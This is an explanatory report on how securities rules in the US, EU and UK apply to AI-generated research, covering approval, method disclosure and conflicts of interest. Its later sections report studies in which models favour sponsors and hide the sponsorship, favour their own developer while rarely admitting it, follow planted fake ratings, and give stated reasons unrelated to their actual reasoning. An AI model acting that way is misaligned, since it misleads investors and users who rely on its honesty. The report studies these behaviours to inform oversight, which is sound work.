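Supervisors have a separate duty from authors. At a broker-dealer, a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed the relevant exams) must approve most retail communications before customers see them. Under FINRA Rule 2210, a written communication is retail if it goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. If it goes to 25 or fewer, it is correspondence, which firms may supervise more flexibly. So the 10,000 tailored versions of the Northmere note might not need principal approval either, if each one counts as a separate communication.

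In Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on 9 July, FINRA (2026) proposed to replace blanket approval of retail communications with a risk-based system, in which each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which ones a principal must approve in advance. FINRA lists eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, and whether the text makes a recommendation or appears tailored to someone. A firm that releases some communications without prior review would have to train its staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence that its procedures work.

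AI is one of FINRA's main reasons for the change. Whether a text needs approval today depends on how widely the firm distributes it and whether it recommends or promotes anything, which is hard to determine when software writes quickly and in bulk. Commenters also told FINRA that requiring human approval fits poorly with using AI to review or approve communications. Under the proposal, a firm could consider the qualifications of the people who validate or supervise the AI tool. Staff could then focus less on individual texts and more on the system that writes them. The firm would remain responsible for every text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

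FINRA applied similar reasoning outside research the same day, when it proposed to end principal approval for late allocations of certain bulk orders, saying the approval had "limited utility" in an automated environment.

FINRA explains in an endnote that a qualified principal would still have to review every retail research report before first use, and that a supervisory analyst, a specialist in reviewing research, could continue to do this. The four-page Northmere note would therefore need approval. A short post praising the company might not, because it would contain too little information to base an investment decision on, and this gives firms a reason to have their software write short posts.

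FINRA would also delete most of Rule 2210(d)(7), which sets specific duties for retail communications that recommend securities. A firm must now have a reasonable basis for the recommendation and offer to supply supporting information. It must also disclose whether it makes a market in the security (stands ready to buy and sell it) and any financial stake that the communication's author holds in it. Instead, FINRA would prohibit unfair or unbalanced references to past recommendations and otherwise rely on its general standard that communications be fair, balanced and not misleading. It argues that this would bring brokers' rules closer to those for investment advisers, and that several of the provisions derive from an adviser rule the SEC has repealed.

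Research reports have their own disclosure rules, so the change would matter mostly for shorter recommendations. It looks like a step backwards for AI-generated text. Software can easily check whether a post states that the firm makes a market in Northmere, but it takes judgement to decide whether leaving that fact out makes the post misleading. A firm that automates its posts would have to trust a model to make that judgement or find a person who can.

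The comment period closed on 11 September. In *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta, writing as a specialist in financial model risk, argues that the debate should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces a communication, not about the choice between prior approval and risk-based supervision. Arroyave, in *Jaime Arroyave Comment Regulatory Notice 26-14*, supports the risk-based approach but finds too little guidance on governing the technology. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) also supports an end to compulsory approval and focuses on the preparer's qualifications. It issues credentials and acknowledges that it would benefit from a rule that gave them weight.

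Connors, Leon and colleagues (2026) explain in *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210* that the proposal still needs SEC review and that FINRA may revise it, so principal approval remains the rule for now. They also point out a drawback for firms, which can now meet the requirement by getting a principal's approval but under the new system would have to show that their whole supervisory framework was reasonable.

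### How much does a reviewer catch?

FINRA's notice includes some of the best available evidence on human approval, though FINRA published it for another purpose. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before filing. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 4,501 communications filed before first use and found that 24% did not fully comply with the rules. Of another 172,898 filed after first use, 10% did not comply. In total, human reviewers had already approved more than 18,000 noncompliant communications.

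The 24% figure comes mostly from new firms. First-year firms made 1,295 of the early filings, and 889 of those, or 69%, failed. Without them, the failure rate for early filings drops to about 6%. Experience seems to matter a lot, although new firms also have to file a wider range of material.

If approval by a person leaves a fault in one communication in ten, a principal's signature on an AI-generated report is weak evidence that the report is sound. Approval may still be useful, because FINRA counts technical faults as well as serious ones, and nobody knows how many errors the principals removed before filing. FINRA also does not separate AI-written communications from the rest.

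Volume makes the problem worse. Human review is still realistic for ordinary published research, but not for every version of a mass-tailored note. At half an hour per note, a reviewer gets through 16 in an eight-hour day. UBS's 60,000 research publications a year would occupy about 17 full-time reviewers, which a large bank can afford. The 10,000 versions of the Northmere note would take one reviewer 625 working days, and most would be out of date before the reviewer reached them.

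A certification adds little assurance that anyone reviewed the report. When the SEC estimated the cost of Regulation AC in 2003, it allowed one minute per report for adding the required statements, across about 1.38 million reports a year, and assumed that the analyst had already done the thinking. If AI generates the report, a person could spend only that minute on it.

Few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to Shaw's *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (2026). DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) interprets FINRA's previous annual oversight report as a sign that FINRA expects either some human oversight or quality-control testing, and as a warning against relying too much on automation.

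A firm could test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts. It might change Northmere's forecast earnings from $2.60 to $2.90 in a few drafts, which would raise the price target from $52 to $58, and count how many reviewers notice. If most approve the drafts, the firm would do better to have reviewers test the pipeline and read a sample of notes closely.

### AI agents and the records they leave

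Supervising the system instead of each document is harder when the system can act by itself. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. An experienced analyst would probably question a figure showing that a pump maker's earnings had tripled overnight, but an agent might accept it and pass it on.

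FINRA returned to agents in its 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that agents may go beyond their task and build on invented information from one step to the next, and that firms may be unable to trace what happened. It suggests that firms limit agents' access to their systems, with no access to trading, payments or account changes, keep detailed activity logs, and establish clear authority to shut an agent down. A firm could follow all of these suggestions and still publish a bad note on Northmere, but the logs would help it find the step that went wrong.

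Existing record-keeping rules capture only part of that history. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, and the SEC expects them to document how they produced each analyst certification. FINRA requires a record of the principal who approved a retail communication. If no principal had to approve it, the firm must record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it, which it can't do if an automated pipeline did both.

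An investigator would need the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved and its drafts to reconstruct how it reached a "buy" rating. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists human review, logs of prompts and outputs, and a record of the model version among the practices that FINRA suggested a year earlier. It is less clear whether a prompt or a discarded draft counts as a communication that a firm must keep. A cautious firm would keep both, because it may be unable to show that a certification was true without them.

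The securities industry is asking to keep fewer records. SIFMA, its main American trade association, urged the SEC to update its retention rules in a 2025 letter, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers*. In a later letter, SIFMA included survey data on costs and argued that the rules generate far more data than regulators need, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules*. That may well be true of routine office messages, but for an AI-generated report, the log may be the only evidence of how a person or a model reached the conclusion.

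### The British senior manager

The United Kingdom can hold an individual responsible regardless of who wrote the report. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm's most senior managers need regulatory approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against the manager personally. To do so, it must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

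This suits AI-generated reports better than a certification of personal views does. The manager responsible for research in London must have run the department properly but doesn't need an opinion on Northmere. Banks and the largest investment firms must also assign every part of the business to a senior manager, so a research pipeline must have a manager responsible for it even if it involves both the research and technology departments. Smaller firms don't have this duty, and it may be less clear who answers for their software.

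The weak point is the word "reasonably", because until the FCA or a tribunal decides a case, a manager can only guess how much testing is enough. If the Northmere note contained an invented earnings figure, the manager's best defence would be a record of the tests the pipeline had passed and of what the firm did when the pipeline failed one. FCA rules go further for trading algorithms and require firms to certify each year that the staff who approve their use are fit for the job. There is no equivalent category for people who approve software that writes research.

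## What must a report say about its method and evidence?

A signature identifies who is responsible for a report's price target, but to spot a bad target, the reader also needs to know how the author reached it and on what evidence. American, EU and British rules all require some account of both. The EU and British rules require the most, including showing how the valuation changes when the assumptions change. But these rules predate language models, and a report can comply with them while omitting facts that are very important when a model did the analysis.

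### How one percentage point changes a rating

The brokerage group's $52 target for Northmere comes from a multiple of earnings. Another common approach is to value a company by the cash it will produce, which shows more clearly how much the valuation depends on the assumptions. Suppose the group's pipeline also covers Eastmoor Valves, a second fictional company, which has no debt and 100 million shares trading at $18. The pipeline forecasts that Eastmoor will have free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of $103 million next year, and assumes that this will then grow by 3% a year indefinitely.

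Cash that arrives later is worth less than cash today. The pipeline therefore reduces each future year's cash flow using a discount rate, which is the annual return that investors would want for taking the risk of owning Eastmoor. If growth never changes, the whole series adds up to a short formula:

Value = next year's free cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

At a discount rate of 8%, Eastmoor is worth $103 million ÷ 0.05, which is $2,060 million or $20.60 a share. That is 14% above the market price, so the group rates the shares "buy". At a rate of 9%, the value is $103 million ÷ 0.06, or $17.17 a share. That is 5% below the market price, so the rating becomes "sell". The value equals the market price at a rate of about 8.7%, and an analyst would struggle to prove that the right rate is 8% rather than 8.7%.

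The growth rate matters just as much. The table shows the value per share under six combinations of assumptions, with next year's cash flow unchanged. Analysts call this a sensitivity analysis.

| Discount rate | 2% growth | 3% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $17.17 | $20.60 | $25.75 |
| 9% | $14.71 | $17.17 | $20.60 |

### What the rules require

In the United States, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* requires broker-dealers to have written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the facts in their stock research come from reliable information. The procedures must also ensure that the firm has a reasonable basis for each rating or price target, explains clearly how it valued the shares, and fairly describes what could stop them from reaching the target. Because these duties concern the firm's procedures, one wrong number would not prove a breach,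 but an untested pipeline would be much harder to defend.

The rule is more specific about ratings. Each report must define the firm's ratings consistently with their plain meaning and state the period they cover. It must also give the percentage of all the firm's rated securities that are rated "buy", "hold" and "sell". If the group rates 90% of companies "buy", readers learn very little from the same rating for Eastmoor.

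Once a firm has had a rating or price target on a company for at least a year, its reports on that company must include a chart of up to three years of share prices, marked with each change of rating or target. Readers can then compare old targets with later prices, even if they know nothing about discount rates. But the chart shows the firm's record, so it could combine two years of an analyst's targets with one year of an AI pipeline's without marking the switch.

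*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) sets basic duties for everyone who produces investment recommendations, including hobbyists. They must separate facts from opinions and estimates, identify important sources, flag any that may be unreliable, label forecasts and price targets, and give the material assumptions behind them. They must also state the date and time they finished the recommendation.

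Banks, investment firms, independent analysts and "experts" must also summarise the valuation method, its assumptions and any changes to either. They must explain what "buy" means, include a risk warning with a sensitivity analysis, and list all the recommendations they issued in the past 12 months, with price targets. An expert is someone who repeatedly proposes investment decisions and either claims financial expertise or writes in a way that would reasonably lead others to assume it. A hobbyist who posts weekly reports from DSA, the open-source pipeline, could qualify as an expert without claiming any expertise, because language models write fluent financial prose.

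Authors must also be able to substantiate any recommendation if the national authority asks. A hobbyist may find this the hardest duty to meet because DSA's records have gaps.

The United Kingdom has kept all these duties. The British text of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016), as it stood on 19 June 2026, has the same wording on method and evidence as the EU text. The government's legislation website warns that it may not show amendments made by the FCA, so a firm should also check the FCA's instruments.

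American investment advisers describe their methods in the Form ADV brochure instead of in each recommendation. Item 8 of the SEC's *Form ADV Part 2* requires them to describe the methods of analysis they use to formulate advice and to explain the material risks of each significant method. They must discuss significant or unusual risks in detail. An adviser that uses a language model to choose discount rates would probably have to treat the model as part of its method of analysis. SEC staff have asked robo-advisers for similar descriptions of their algorithms.

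But the brochure describes the firm's methods in general, so an adviser can comply without disclosing the 8% behind a particular recommendation. A client's copy can also be out of date. If a new model makes the description materially inaccurate, the adviser must promptly correct the version filed with the SEC, but generally doesn't have to send clients the correction until the annual update. Its fiduciary duty may require it to tell them sooner if the change is material.

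The table shows what these rules would make the group disclose about Eastmoor.

| Fact about the Eastmoor valuation | FINRA Rule 2241 | EU and UK regulation | Form ADV Item 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Yes | Yes | As a general method only |
| The 8% discount rate and 3% growth | Probably, as part of a clear explanation | Yes | No |
| The fall to $17.17 at a 9% rate | Only if a fair account of the risks needs it | Yes, in the sensitivity analysis | No |
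| The source of the cash flow figures | No explicit duty to list sources | Yes, if important | No |
| The share of the group's ratings that are "buy" | Yes, in each report | Yes, in a separate quarterly publication | No |
| The language model that proposed 8% | No explicit duty | Possibly, as part of the method | Possibly, as a general method |

### Projections outside research reports

FINRA's Rule 2210 generally prohibits brokers from predicting investment performance in communications with the public, but FINRA has long allowed price targets in research reports. The two other exceptions were for certain investment analysis tools and for hypothetical illustrations of mathematical principles. A sales email predicting a 14% return on Eastmoor would have broken the rule.

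In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception, for projected performance and targeted returns. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) lists three conditions. The firm must have written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the communication is relevant to the intended audience's likely finances and goals. It must give that audience enough information to understand the projection's criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations. It must also keep records of the projection's source. FINRA generally does not allow such projections in material for a mass retail audience.

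FINRA first proposed a change of this kind in 2017. SEC staff approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the Commission suspended that approval within days. State securities regulators opposed the 2026 version unless it included stronger protection for retail investors, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*. They wanted firms to send retail investors projections only as part of a recommendation, and to have procedures to ensure that recipients could understand them. FINRA rejected the first request. It responded to the second by saying that it intends projections to go only to investors with the necessary expertise and resources, but it didn't add that test to the rule.

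FINRA also dropped a condition from its February draft that required a projection's assumptions to have a reasonable basis, supported by records. Savage (2026), writing for FINRA in *Response to Comments*, explains that the general standards already ban unwarranted forecasts, and that FINRA could not identify a baseless projection that would comply with them. This may be correct, but an investigator could now have less evidence to examine. The final rule requires a record of where the projection came from, so a firm might comply by recording only the name of the language model that proposed 8%, even if nobody can explain the choice.

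A broker may also use a projection from an outside company, which could include an AI supplier. According to Savage, FINRA would not generally expect the broker to verify every assumption behind the projection, but would expect the broker to evaluate the source and assess whether the available information supports the projection. A broker that knows almost nothing about how a supplier's model works would struggle to do either.

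### What is different about a language model

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model might produce a discount rate of 8% in one run and 9% in the next, with equally good arguments for each. Developers can reduce the randomness and use ordinary software for the arithmetic, but the rate may still have to come from the model. A sensitivity analysis would show how a 9% rate changes the valuation, but not that the model had produced 9% in almost half of its runs.

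A supplier may also replace the model with another version between reports. The group's January and June notes on Eastmoor could then use different discount rates even though the company and the pipeline's instructions stayed the same. The EU and British duty to summarise changes in methodology arguably covers this. Rule 2241 requires an explanation of the current method but does not explicitly require a description of changes.

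A model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that this can happen even when a model has no incentive to deceive. For example, the Eastmoor note might attribute the 8% rate to steady orders when the model had copied it from a website. Human analysts also rationalise their decisions, but a supervisor can question them and inspect their spreadsheets. The group can test a model's explanation by replacing the steady orders with volatile ones. If the model still proposes 8%, the stated reason probably had little influence.

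Models also invent sources and figures, although this may be less common than putting a real number in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 scientific papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The equivalent error in the Eastmoor note would be a $103 million figure that appears in the annual report but is cash flow before investment, which would make the valuation too high.

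Software that only checks whether "103" appears in the filing would accept that mistake. In the scientific papers, checks of this kind accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also uses the surrounding text to identify the right source. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of the claims tested, and most of the claims it didn't approve were traceable too. A research department could use a similar tool to clear some numbers and send the rest to a person, though the tool may not have the same accuracy on company filings.

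### How accurate is AI financial analysis?

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated stock research with professional reports. The researchers, who work at JPMorganChase, collected 100 professional reports on 25 large American companies from two unnamed research firms. They then had AI research agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity write reports on the same companies for the same periods. The table compares the agents with the first of the two firms. Quality scores run from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

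| Measure | Best agent | Worst agent | Professional firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.84 |
| Quality of assumptions | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Revenue forecast error | 18.7% | 24.7% | 10.6% |
| Free cash flow forecast error | 9.5% | 18.5% | 51.9% |
| Price target error after six months | 19.1% | 49.3% | 30.2% |
| "Buy" and "sell" ratings with the right direction after six months | 76.9% | 61.8% | 53.3% |

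The professionals wrote better reports than the agents and forecast revenue much more accurately. Their forecasts of free cash flow, the starting point of the Eastmoor valuation, were far worse. All four agents were better at predicting whether a share would rise or fall, but the comparison covers only 25 companies over two quarters, so luck could account for much of the difference. The agents' price targets were too high on average, by 4% to 25% after six months, compared with just under 4% for the professional firm.

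The score most relevant to method disclosure measures whether a report states, justifies and stress-tests its assumptions. Neither the professionals nor any agent averaged above "fair" on it, so requiring a report to explain its assumptions doesn't guarantee a good explanation, even from a person. GPT-5 gave the quality scores after agreeing with human experts on 80% of comparisons in a small trial. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

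*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) classified 20,682 failures by twenty models on financial questions. About 49% of the failures involved missing or incomplete information, 45% involved misunderstanding, and 9% involved invention, with some failures counted twice. These shares don't show how often the models failed, but the rate of invention ranged from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3. The level of risk could therefore differ greatly between two reports that both disclose using "a language model" without naming it.

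*Fin-RATE* (2026) tested models on SEC filings and found that the two most common kinds of error were invention and misunderstanding, which includes confusing one company or financial measure with another. A second model used as a checker might miss the same mistakes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that recent models had significant difficulty detecting expert-verified errors in realistic financial documents. So a statement that "an AI system checked this report" gives the reader little reassurance unless the firm also discloses how many planted errors the system catches in testing.

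### When companies write for the model

Rule 2241 and the EU regulation both require reliable sources, and an annual report filed with the SEC would normally count as one. But Bloomberg Government reported that some companies draft their filings to steer AI models away from bad news. If Eastmoor disclosed the loss of a major customer in the middle of a 200-page filing, the pipeline could miss it and still forecast 3% growth, even if every sentence in the filing were true.

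Bradford Levy, the Chicago professor whose students reorder filings, has other students try to undo the bias this creates. He told Bloomberg Government that investors need to anticipate this behaviour when they write prompts. The brokerage group could run the pipeline on Eastmoor's filing several times, reordering the sections each time. If the rating changes, it depends on the layout as well as the content.

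Shorter filings might help, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is considering cuts to the required disclosures on risk factors and executive pay. Levy thinks the campaign against long filings is increasingly irrelevant now that AI can read them, but his own class exercise suggests that length still matters for some models. Even so, removing risk disclosures would be a crude solution, because a model can't find information that a company leaves out.

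### What an adequate disclosure would contain

An adequate method disclosure would give readers the valuation and its evidence, explain which parts the model chose, and report how consistent and accurate the model is at that task. For Eastmoor, with invented test results, it might look like this:

> The group divides forecast free cash flow of $103 million by a discount rate of 8% minus growth of 3%. At a 9% discount rate, the value falls from $20.60 to $17.17 and the rating becomes "sell". A language model (name and version) proposed the cash flow forecast and both rates from Eastmoor's latest annual report and two quarterly reports. In 100 runs, 64 supported "buy" and 36 supported "sell". An analyst reviewed the results and chose 8%. In the latest test of the pipeline, 3% of the figures did not match their sources. The group changed models on 1 October and has tested the new version on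 50 past reports.

Existing rules cover the first two sentences, at least in the EU and the UK. The split between runs would be the most useful addition, because a reader who learns that 36 of 100 runs supported "sell" would probably trust the "buy" less. But runs can agree on a wrong answer, for example if the model misreads the cash flow figure the same way every time, so the disclosure also needs an error rate from a test against the original documents.

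The group should report serious errors separately, because the error rate counts a wrong page reference the same as a wrong discount rate, which could turn "buy" into "sell". It should also state how many figures it checked and report results from the model version it currently uses. It could put the valuation and the split between runs on the first page and link to the rest, because both Rule 2241 and the EU regulation allow links for some of the required information.

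Repeated runs cost money, so a small publisher might reasonably test a sample of its reports instead of every one. Regulators could require much of this without writing a new rule. FINRA could issue guidance that a "clear explanation of any valuation method used" includes the model's role and how consistent its answers are. The SEC could issue similar guidance for Item 8 of the brochure, where an adviser could describe the model, its known weaknesses and its test results once for all clients.

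### The trade-secret objection

Firms may object that detailed disclosure would let competitors copy a pipeline that took years to build. The EU regulation and its British version already allow for this. A recommendation must direct readers to "detailed" information about the valuation and its assumptions, unless the author used a proprietary model. In that case "material" information about the model is enough, though the regulation does not define either word.

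A bank could try to apply this concession too widely. Most pipelines include a proprietary language model from a technology company, even if the valuation uses a textbook formula. If the language model made the whole method proprietary, nearly every AI-generated report would qualify for the weaker duty. Treating the parts separately would make more sense. The Eastmoor formula is in standard finance textbooks, so the group should explain it in detail and limit the concession to its prompts, the supplier's model and any data it has paid for.

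The trade-secret objection is strongest for the exact prompts, which competitors could copy and companies could use to write filings that the pipeline would misread. The sample disclosure contains no prompts or code, and a rival would learn very little about building a pipeline from its 8% discount rate, 64–36 split or 3% error rate. Some firms may want to keep those results private because they are embarrassing, but that doesn't make them trade secrets.

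An author must substantiate a recommendation when an EU or British authority asks, so the authority could request confidential prompts, test records and source documents without making them public. But the group can't hand over what its supplier refuses to provide. Its contract could partly solve this by requiring the supplier to give notice of new versions and keep old ones available for testing. The group's own tests would supply much of the remaining evidence, since it can measure how often a model misreads a filing without knowing how the supplier trained it.

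## Which conflicts of interest must be disclosed, and where can they sit in an AI system?

A reader could check every assumption behind Northmere's $52 price target without learning that the brokerage group hopes to earn fees from the company. American, EU and British rules therefore require research to disclose the main financial interests of the people and firms behind it. In an AI system, pressure towards a "buy" rating can also come from the instructions, a data supplier or the model's training. The existing rules work fairly well when a known person or firm stands to gain, but much less well when the model is unintentionally biased.

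### The settlement that separated research from banking

During the dot-com boom, large American banks published flattering research on companies to win their investment banking business. Regulators took action against twelve banks and two individuals, which led to the $875 million Global Research Analyst Settlement of 2003 (Roland, *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, 2025). According to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the banks also had to build information barriers between analysts and bankers, fund independent research and publish standard disclosures.

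Compliance staff often had to chaperone conversations between research and investment banking. The banks complained that the settlement restricted harmless contact, such as a banker listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's management (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Agrees to Ease Long Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks*, 2025).

The parties to the settlement expected general rules to replace it eventually, and FINRA's Rule 2241 took effect in 2015. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the banks asked a federal court in June and December 2025 to end their remaining obligations, and the SEC consented on 5 December. The court has since approved the change.

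Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal*, mainly to the loss of the chaperones. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that Rule 2241 also covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. Levitt's example of misconduct was an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly sought business from a planned share sale in 2014. Cook points out that analysts at several of the settling banks did the same in that sale. Neither the chaperones nor FINRA's rules, which already prohibited the misconduct, prevented it.

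Chaperones would be of little use with AI, because confidential information can reach a research note without a conversation for them to join. If the group's analysts and bankers share one AI system, it could retrieve a confidential memo about Northmere's share sale while drafting the note. Rule 2241's broader requirement for information barriers fits this case better, and the group could meet it by limiting which files the research pipeline can open.

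### Interests that a report must disclose

The table compares FINRA Rule 2241 with the fuller duties that banks and experts have under EU Delegated Regulation 2016/958 and its British version.

| Interest | FINRA Rule 2241 | EU and UK regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's stake in the company | 1% or more of any class of common shares | A net long or short position above 0.5% of the share capital |
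| The company's stake in the firm | No specific threshold | Above 5% of the firm's share capital |
| Investment banking | Managed a share sale or received banking fees in the past 12 months, or expects or intends to seek fees in the next three | Led a public offer in the past 12 months, or had an agreement to provide investment services |
| The analyst's own holdings | Any financial interest of the analyst or their household | Any interest that could impair objectivity |
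| The analyst's pay | Pay that depends partly on the firm's banking revenue, or any pay from the company | Pay tied directly to the firm's investment services or trading fees |
| Anything else | Any material conflict that the analyst, or a colleague able to influence the report, knows or has reason to know about | Any relationship or circumstance that may reasonably be expected to impair objectivity |

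Suppose Northmere has 50 million shares and the group owns 400,000 of them, worth $16 million. The group must disclose this 0.8% stake in Frankfurt and London, but the stake is below FINRA's 1% threshold in New York. That threshold counts only shares the firm owns, so if the group held a short position in Northmere instead, it would have to disclose the position in New York only if it amounted to another material conflict.

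FINRA's rule clearly requires disclosure if the group plans to seek the work on Northmere's share sale within three months. Only the general duty in the last row could apply if the group will not bid for another five months.

In the EU, MiFID II also requires a firm that presents its work as investment research to physically separate analysts from staff with conflicting interests, or to use other barriers if separation would be excessive for its size. Analysts may not promise favourable coverage and generally may not trade against their own recommendations. The FCA has equivalent rules. A firm can avoid these duties by labelling a note a marketing communication and stating in it that the firm did not follow the rules on independent research. Under MiFID II, disclosing a conflict is a last resort, for when the firm's other arrangements can't reliably protect clients.

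Some of these disclosures would mislead readers of an AI-generated report. A language model has no brokerage account, household or bonus, so a fully automated note could truthfully state that no analyst owns Northmere shares or receives pay linked to banking. Readers might then think the note was more independent than one by a human analyst, even if the pipeline's instructions favoured banking clients.

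### SIFMA's case for looser rules

The American securities industry wants to disclose less. SIFMA's *Form Meets Function* (2025) proposes replacing several specific disclosures with a standard statement that the firm may do business with the company, own its shares or make a market in them. Firms would add details only for conflicts they judge material. SIFMA argues that firms already keep research independent, and that searching for conflicts the analyst doesn't know about does little for investors.

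An interest can't bias an analyst who doesn't know about it, so the argument has some force. But a pipeline may have access to files its human reviewer never sees, so the analyst's ignorance is weaker evidence than it used to be that the research is unbiased. A statement that the group "may" do business with Northmere would also be true of almost any bank and any large company, and readers wouldn't learn from it that the group is trying to win this share sale. Specific disclosures should also be getting easier to produce, since software can compare a list of companies with a list of clients.

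SIFMA also wants to drop the disclosure of analyst pay linked to investment banking, arguing that Rule 2241 already prohibits such pay. But the rule bars a firm from paying an analyst for helping with a particular deal, while allowing bonuses from overall profits that include banking revenue, which the disclosure covers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also directs regulators to require this disclosure, so FINRA may not be free to remove it.

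SIFMA's proposal on formatting is easier to accept. Rule 2241 requires the price chart to be a line graph of daily closing prices and some disclosures to appear on the front page. SIFMA would require only that the information be clear and prominent, which makes sense for research that most clients read on a screen.

In April 2026, FINRA (2026) listed "streamlining research rules consistent with applicable statutes" among its current projects but had not filed a proposal with the SEC. Separately, FINRA plans to delete most of Rule 2210(d)(7), which would loosen disclosure requirements for shorter recommendations.

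### Where a conflict can enter the pipeline

The table lists six places where a conflict could enter the group's software, and a way to look for each.

| Place | Possible conflict | How the group could check |
|---|---|---|
| Product list | The app can recommend only funds that the group manages | Compare the list with the wider market |
| Goal | Developers tuned the model to increase trading | Compare its advice before and after tuning |
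| Instructions | The prompt asks for favourable treatment of banking clients | Remove the request and run the pipeline again |
| Paid data | Northmere pays the company that supplies the ratings | Ask who pays the supplier, and run the pipeline without its data |
| Model supplier | The supplier has an interest in the company under discussion | Change the company's name, or use another supplier's model |
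| Training | The model leans towards "buy" or towards famous companies | Give it balanced evidence and count the ratings |

A conflict in the product list can be hard to see because every recommendation may be the best one on the list. A conflict in the system's goal can affect advice without appearing in any instruction. In both situations the firm knows about its own interest, so ordinary disclosure duties can apply. The SEC's case against Schwab over the cash in its robo-adviser's portfolios, discussed below, involved a conflict built into the product's design.

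Even a mild instruction can bias a model's recommendations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 language models a prompt from a flight-booking company that suggested, but did not order, giving priority to certain airlines. When a user asked them to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a related test, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

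Flights are much easier to compare than shares, and newer models may behave differently. But Wu and colleagues also tested a financial product, a sponsored predatory loan, which GPT-5.1 recommended 71% of the time. A brokerage could reduce the disclosure problem by having ordinary software add the conflict statement rather than relying on the model to include it.

Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of these experiments on twelve models, and a short prompt from the user removed the sponsorship effect in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. This doesn't help someone who receives a finished research note, because they never write a prompt.

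A conflict can also influence a model that merely receives information about it. In one test from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 short, and ending a research programme would save $75,000. The study found that models can mention such a bonus openly but treat it as a business reason rather than an interest to set aside. The group should therefore keep its banking plans out of the research pipeline's prompts, even if it intends to disclose them to readers.

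Data bought from a supplier can carry someone else's conflict of interest. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave language models fake analyst ratings along with other information. The models followed the fake ratings about 30% of the time on average, with a range from 10% to 60%. If Northmere had paid a data supplier for a favourable rating, the pipeline might repeat it even though the group had no conflict of its own. The group might not know about the payment, and American rules do not clearly require it to find out.

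### The model supplier's interests

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. The researchers changed only the company's name. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

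The models may have treated this as a question about the named company, in which case different answers could be legitimate. A second test makes that explanation less convincing. The user asked whether any company would use language models to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the prompt included a tweet that merely tagged one company. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic when the tweet tagged it.

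In the bubble test, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases in their tests were small, and that they developed the tests mainly on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of suppliers. The results also don't show that Anthropic intended the bias. The bias would hardly matter in a note on a pump maker, but a bank that rents a model to analyse AI companies should test for it.

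Suppliers may also sell advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can show ads below its answers to some users on its free and Go plans, while Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads. A payment that changed the answer itself would be much harder for users to notice than an ad below it.

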